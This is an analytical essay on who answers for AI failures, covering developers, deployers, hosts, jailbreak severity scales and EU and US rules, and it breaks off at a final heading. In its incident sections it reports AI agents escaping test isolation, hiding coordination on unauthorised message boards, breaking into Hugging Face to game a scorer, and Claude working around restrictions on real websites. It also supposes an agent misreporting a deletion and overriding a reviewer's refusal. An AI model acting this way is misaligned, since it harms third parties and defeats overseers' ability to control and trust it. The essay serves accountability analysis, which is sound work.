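Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes dividing authority between the company that develops a model and the company that deploys it. The developer should govern release, because it sees dangerous abilities first. The deployer should authorise each high-impact action, because it knows the local facts and suffers the consequences. If an action carries both kinds of risk, Wang wants both companies to have a say. One of the paper's examples is a change to a live business system, where the developer sees the command but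 only the business knows what depends on the system.

Suppose the pharmacy tells its agent to remove duplicate records, and the agent deletes 40,000 records, including current prescriptions. Wang's division of responsibility works well for the simple version of this accident. Database administrators run deletion commands every day, so there is no reason for a classifier to block one, and the same command would have been harmless on a test copy. The pharmacy knew this was the live database and could have made a backup first or given the agent a login without permission to delete, so it bears most of the responsibility, even though the model made the mistake.

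If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a person who spends 30 seconds authorising each one needs almost 17 hours. Wang asks for authorisation only where the impact is high, but someone still has to decide in advance which actions qualify. If the pharmacy requires approval for any command that deletes more than ten records, the agent can delete all 40,000 in batches of ten without approval. A daily limit on deletions would work better. The deployer's main decision is therefore usually which permissions to give the agent, made weeks before the accident by someone who had to guess what the agent might do.

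The proposal works less well when the model itself defeats the approval. Suppose the agent tells the reviewer it will remove 40 duplicates and then deletes 40,000 records. Or suppose the reviewer refuses, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to delete the records anyway. The pharmacy shouldn't have left the password there, but it authorised neither deletion. Whether a model describes its plans accurately and respects a refusal depends largely on its training, which the developer judged good enough for release.

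Wang considers a related objection, that deployers can't see a model's hidden failure modes, and answers that developers should disclose more. Disclosure would help the pharmacy decide how much to trust its agent, though a warning wouldn't have stopped the deletion. It seems fairer to hold the deployer accountable for the authority it gave the agent, and the developer accountable when the model exceeds that authority.

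Wang acknowledges a possible bias, since the paper favours an approach much like Wang's earlier proposal, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. That system keeps the approval, conditions and outcome of each action in a single record that doesn't depend on any one supplier. Even someone who rejects the rest of the argument could use the record to check whether the reviewer approved 40 deletions or 40,000. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang treats this as a reason to give deployers more authority, though it could equally be a reason to demand more from their suppliers.

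### Depending on companies you can't see into

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). In such a chain, companies depend on their suppliers, but each can see only part of what the others do. The pharmacy depends on Amazon, and through Amazon on Anthropic, for training and classifiers that it can't inspect. Anthropic can't see what the pharmacy has connected to the model. A patient whose prescription has vanished deals only with the pharmacy, and may not know that the other two companies are involved.

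More openness between suppliers wouldn't fully solve this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, but also that a company may not realise it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when different companies' systems are combined. For example, Anthropic might retrain a classifier that then wrongly blocks some of the pharmacy's clean-up requests. The pharmacy's software then switches to a weaker model, which misreads the rule for spotting duplicates. Anthropic could have tested its classifier thoroughly, and the pharmacy its original agent, without either finding the fault.

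The paper proposes dividing responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In this version of the accident, the pharmacy still bears the most responsibility, because it chose the fallback model and could have tested it. But Anthropic's share would grow if it had known that the new classifier often interrupted database work and hadn't told anyone.

Dividing responsibility this way requires knowing who supplied what, which outsiders often don't know. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which builds on Cobbe's work, reports that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between companies in these chains. Publishing a list of which company runs each layer on each cloud would be an easy improvement. Customers currently have to piece this information together from several companies' help pages, and the answer for Bedrock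 changed within months.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Users can then separate the model from its safeguards. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but whoever runs it can train that away. They can also leave out the classifier, which is a separate program. As with GPT-2, the developer can neither monitor how people use the model nor recall it. It can publish a repaired version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

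Keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives a model the protection that is hardest to remove. The Frontier Model Forum describes the limits of this approach. The biology that helps a model with vaccines can also help someone modify a pathogen, and a model may work out dangerous methods by combining harmless facts. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training. Developers have tried removing dangerous knowledge after training, but users may be able to restore it with a small dataset.

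Open-weight models can still have safeguards when a company hosts them. AWS itself sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Bedrock, and as the host it can add filters and keep logs. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) at first addressed model providers, and the organisation later extended it to hosting services, companies that adapt models and application developers. But a host's safeguards can't stop someone who downloads the model instead, which may be why Amazon exempts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from the abuse logging it applies to OpenAI's closed ones.

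The case for open release is still strong. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open model, GLM-5.2, after the attack on its systems. A business with its own copy of a model can keep using it when a developer or a government withdraws it, and it doesn't have to let any supplier store its data. Researchers can study the model's internals, and evaluators can publish what they find without asking the developer for access. Open release also spreads control. According to Stanford figures that Wang cites, industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

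The case for publishing open weights and the case against strict classifiers are both weaker for abilities that attackers can't get from existing open models. Publishing a model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 would have given attackers those skills before defenders had repaired the flaws it could find. Because a developer can still publish after waiting six months but can't take back a published model, it has good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear.

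A developer that publishes a model's weights can't answer for every later use, only for what it knew and did beforehand. It chose the training data, decided when to publish, and told the public what the model could do. It can also test the model with the refusals removed, as an attacker would have it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025 by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers know that anyone can train the refusals away, so a developer that tested only the version with refusals intact would have a poor excuse if someone later removed them.

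## Failures in 2026 and who answered for them

A developer can withdraw a model if it hasn't published the model's weights. On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer. There were no reports of anyone being harmed. A month later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI largely decided for itself what to stop and for how long. In October, Anthropic disclosed several smaller incidents of its own.

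| | Fable 5 bypass (June) | Hugging Face intrusion (July) | Claude's actions on real websites (disclosed in October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which layer failed | The cyber classifier, in one narrow respect | The models' training and their isolation from the internet; classifiers were off and monitoring wasn't running | The model's training; detection was slow |
| Who found out | Amazon's researchers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI days later | Anthropic, after about two months in one case |
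| Who acted | The US government, then Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who explained | Anthropic at length; the government and Amazon very little | Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic |
| Who bore the cost | Anthropic and its customers | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through delayed research | The websites' owners, slightly |

### Four days on sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Despite the model's safeguards, Amazon's researchers then got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon distributed the model and was one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in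 the company.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, and that the news reached the government almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called officials, according to Axios.

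By Anthropic's account, the government called the company at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The government treats giving a model to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick by phone that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

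The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass before the government acted, Tom's Hardware reported. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and would have avoided the order by fixing the fault or pausing access. An official added that the two sides had talked for hours early that Friday. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a security threat. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and most come from unnamed sources.

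Amazon's spokesperson confirmed only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, and cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that source is right, the government acted on a test it had prompted, run by a company with a large financial stake in the result.

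### How dangerous was the bypass?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the government's evidence as verbal, and the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code, which its first statement hadn't mentioned, and said it had tried the same task on eight other models. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

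The eight-model test is good evidence that what Amazon got from Fable 5 was of little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone with more time might have used it to get something that only Fable 5 could produce. Anthropic also ran the test itself. An official told Axios that the government had done its own tests, but did not give the results.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, since the researchers had only asked what any defender would ask. Fortune (2026) reported that, by her account, the technique consisted entirely of the words "Fix this code." Other security experts wrote to the administration that competing models had the same weakness.

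The government's alarm over the bypass was still understandable, because Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The bypass was also a failure by Anthropic's own standard, since the classifier should have stopped those requests even if they fell within the safety margin.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Anthropic reported this in its model card. From that description, UK AISI's jailbreak could have been considerably more useful to an attacker than Amazon's, but Amazon's was the one that led to an order.

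This makes it more plausible that the bypass was only the trigger. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report of a second dispute, over Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that earlier clashes had anything to do with the order.

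Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those available only through an API.

### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and demanded more. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

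Anthropic, by contrast, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were good in general but the first repair was poor. In that case, the government kept a well-protected model off the market for almost three weeks because of a single technique.

Much of the disruption affected people who had done nothing wrong. Customers lost access to a model they had just begun using, and when it came back it interrupted ordinary debugging more often. Defenders using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems lost access for at least two weeks. OpenAI was not involved, but in early July its GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company had daily technical discussions about the release.

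Anthropic also accepted closer supervision. It promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its fixes so that officials could test them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic was held to account in Bovens's sense, because the government could question it and impose a serious penalty. But the order gave no details of the security concern, and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance what it had to prove. Officials explained their reasons largely through anonymous remarks to journalists. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".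 Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

A test published in late July shows why the government's choice of target could look odd from outside. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but getting past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Anthropic had retrained its classifier before the test, so the results don't show how the June version would have done. The government's priorities are also defensible. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and weak safeguards matter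 less on a model that can do less harm.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute in June was about how serious the bypass was, and there was no common way to measure that. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of its four-axis Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
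| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does the technique work? | A single flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or the first or second try |
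| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically level 0, however easy it is to find and use. For any other jailbreak, whoever applies the scale may raise the level set by the sum but can't lower it.

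The level can be raised because addition alone can understate a danger. For example, a technique might work once in a hundred tries on a single program, yet reveal an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The level can also go up if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing.

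By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably score 0, because eight other models could do what Fable 5 did. Anthropic benefits from that result, and it wrote the rule just after the government shut down its product. The rule is still sensible, because stopping a model from doing what any competitor's model will do protects almost nobody. But it ties every developer's standard to the least careful developer. If a rival released an equally capable model with safeguards that anyone could break for $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop from critical to informational, even though Fable 5 would be as dangerous as before.

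The draft also doesn't settle who should do the scoring. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast it responds to new jailbreaks, so it would be grading its own failures. Gleave runs FAR.AI and has contacts at many developers. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they report, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act at all (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). A rule that nobody may lower a score doesn't help much if the developer can choose a low one to start with.

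CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. It proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion. The main addition is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Depth seems worth including because a jailbreak that lasts through a whole attack is far more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer.

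Anthropic still labels its scale an early draft. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's scale. The proposal does not commit developers or governments to a particular response at each level.

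### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. It had switched off the classifiers that protect its public products because, as OpenAI (2026) later explained, it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The models were not supposed to have open internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to 13. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. In the process, the models used accounts on four other services.

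OpenAI ran these internal tests without most of the safeguards it sells with its models, so the incident was mostly not a failure of those safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Bundling safeguards with a release doesn't protect the public when the developer runs the model internally without them.

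In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using an internal service as an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents took that service down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents were using a new message board. According to OpenAI, the original message board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July 5 response.

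Readers can't tell from this who had the information or which procedure should have passed it on, as with the September 11 report that Thompson criticised. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response and says it is still reviewing the practices involved.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It stopped the attack, began to reconstruct what had happened and went public on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its models were responsible. On July 19, an internal alarm went off over unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had gone on to attack. By the next day, investigators had connected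 that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and published its first account on July 21. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had not also attacked its own network.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Its scale probably was, but the incident was less surprising because similar ones had already been reported. METR's report on misbehaviour inside four AI companies, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping their test environments, as The Decoder notes. The day before it disclosed this incident, OpenAI described a separate case in which a model escaped and posted to a public website, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

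### What OpenAI disclosed and who examined it

OpenAI published its first account quickly, but it gave little detail. The security expert Marcus Hutchins complained in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was a publicity announcement first and an admission second. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company promised a full report with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences, and for details of the attack that others could study.

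Hugging Face published its own analysis on July 29, and OpenAI's 37-page report followed on August 26. Forlini found OpenAI's report noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report also left out the instructions that staff had given the models, which would have helped outsiders judge how far the models went beyond what they were asked to do.

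On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

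Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The check they were trying to beat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Models that cover up cheating are more worrying than models that look for an answer key, so METR's conclusion is a good argument for letting outsiders see the records.

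Because of its terms, METR's investigation did not examine who was responsible at OpenAI. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, although METR states that no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted in its report. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

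So the independent investigators could explain the models' behavior, but the only account of what OpenAI's managers did came from OpenAI. If a careless employee caused a break-in at a hospital, few people would accept an inquiry that examined the employee's motives but not how the employee was supervised.

OpenAI responded by locking away the research model, holding up some of its training for the two weeks described earlier, and moving staff to work on security and alignment. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In the internal incident that Rein described, a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to review it. Under this rule, staff would have paused it about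 two hours sooner. OpenAI also says it has made clearer who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which addresses the failure in May more directly than any monitor could.

Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack without help, while leading commercial models refused to analyse its logs. The attackers reached some private data. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its vetted programme for defenders, whose tools could have helped during the attack.

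### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. On October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it disclosed that during tests and staff use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

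The best-known case happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so the direct harm was small. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports. That criticism was fair, because a false tip that got past the filter could have misdirected an investigation for those two months. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, which also suggests that developers can't safely limit monitoring to their most capable models.

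### Why the responses were so different

The US government shut down a product within about a day of learning about a bypass that had hurt nobody. After an intrusion into another company, OpenAI decided which work to pause, when to resume it, which investigators to invite and what they could examine. A committee of its board supervised, but nobody outside the company ordered it to stop anything in July. The European Commission was reportedly asking questions by the autumn.

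Some of the difference is reasonable. Fable 5 was on sale, so anyone could have tried Amazon's technique that night, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it. An order restricting customers' access has no effect on a model without customers. OpenAI also reported itself and paused voluntarily, while the government believed, rightly or wrongly, that Anthropic was refusing to act.

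These reasons don't fully justify the gap. The danger at OpenAI hadn't clearly passed by July 21. OpenAI had worked out how the agents reached the internet, but it called its findings preliminary, and a week later it was still finding other accounts that its models had used. An official told Axios in June that only Mythos met the bar for a national security threat, but would have had to reconsider after an OpenAI model broke into a company with no human directing it. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may explain part of the gap, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

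Whatever the cause, the two outcomes give developers a poor incentive. A company that releases a model with strong safeguards risks a shutdown if one outsider finds one gap, while a company that runs a stronger model internally with fewer safeguards risks mainly embarrassment, even if the model attacks someone. The shutdown may also discourage outside researchers from reporting problems. Amazon promptly reported the gap to Anthropic, as a responsible tester should, and a conversation with officials two or three days into the launch then led to everyone losing access to the model. A smaller company that depended on Fable 5 might hesitate to report the next bypass.

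The proposals that came out of the summer would only partly fix this. Anthropic's scale and CNAS's standing process both deal with jailbreaks, but nobody jailbroke the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would have no severity level. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these should establish which models were involved, in what conditions, and with which safeguards running. As long as such investigations are voluntary, the company whose models caused the damage can still decide which of those questions an outsider may ask.

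## Duties set by regulation

Developers can choose which investigators to invite, but they must answer a regulator with a legal right to ask. By December 2026, the EU and California had laws in force for companies that develop the most powerful models, and New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government still relied mainly on a voluntary scheme. All four focus on the developer, but they differ widely in which failures developers must report and whether anyone can take a model off the market.

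### What the EU expects of a developer

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company that puts such a model on the European market is its provider. Since August 2025, providers have had to test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

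A voluntary code fills in the details of the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the best guide yet to what the EU wants from frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires each company that signs it to submit a Model Report by the time a model goes on sale. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office may see evidence that the public never does. The model doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and the office can let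 a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late.

Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents that their models led to, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

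The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. The first report may be incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version must include a root cause analysis covering any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. For a bundled release, this analysis is probably the most useful part of the report because it shows which layer needs repair.

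A jailbreak that harms nobody doesn't trigger these deadlines, but a signatory still has to update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for safety. A universal jailbreak would probably require an update, but Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 might not have, since weaker models could do the same work.

The Code also addresses the problem of many hands, much as Thompson recommended. A large company can meet the Code's rule on responsibility by assigning oversight to a board committee and risk management to particular executives. At least one other executive, who does not also run research or products, must monitor those risks. If a classifier fails, the AI Office can then ask who was assigned to check it.

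### When a customer becomes a provider

A business that builds on another company's model doesn't normally take on these duties, but it can become a provider by changing the model enough. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁶, which few companies could afford. The online pharmacy that gives Fable 5 some instructions and a database login is far below that threshold.

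Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger a model poses. Training away a model's refusals takes very little of it, so somebody could do this to an open-weight model and publish the result while remaining far below the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, which leaves it some room to treat such a case differently.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents with those systems doesn't cover the reporting duty for developers of general-purpose models. If a diagnostic device built on a frontier model injures a patient, the device's maker and the model's developer could therefore each have to report it.

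### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, this power covers any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

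The Commission can ask a provider for documents, then for access to the model to run its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then request that the provider comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission can request new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before any request, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make promises from that dialogue legally binding.

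The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and the office keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, could interview company staff during investigations, and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The office's staff have to cover every large developer, and a tip from an employee may help them more than another Model Report.

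A regulator also needs to know which company to pursue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives the Commission a company in the EU to hold accountable. But OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on releases, and the framework doesn't describe any way for the Irish board to block a release.

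According to the same document, OpenAI staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, investigate it, and work out whether any law requires a report. With a deadline of two or five days, they will often have to report before they understand what happened. They may also disagree about when the reporting period began. If some staff see warning signs that never reach the leaders in charge, as happened before the Hugging Face attack, lawyers could argue about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

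### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing the risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluation. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

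Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to make them vague. It would be much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a commitment to a stated miss rate for its classifier. The law gives no official the power to withdraw a model.

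SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to check compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does help whistleblowers by barring retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

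New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after the legislature had rewritten it to resemble California's law. The two laws define a reportable incident the same way. But according to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, and has no whistleblower protections. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

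The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not whether its safeguards work. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. A developer will usually be able to name another party when a cloud provider runs the classifiers and a customer chooses the tools.

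### The federal order of June 2

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

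The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, and it doesn't require anyone to report a jailbreak. Its firmest instruction about misuse is for the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so in the hospital case it creates greater legal risk for the attacker than for the developer.

Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, wrote that the order was "voluntary in form" but created a substantial process for reviewing models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave developers another reason to cooperate. Anthropic has since promised to take part in another of the order's projects, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

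### One bypass under four regimes

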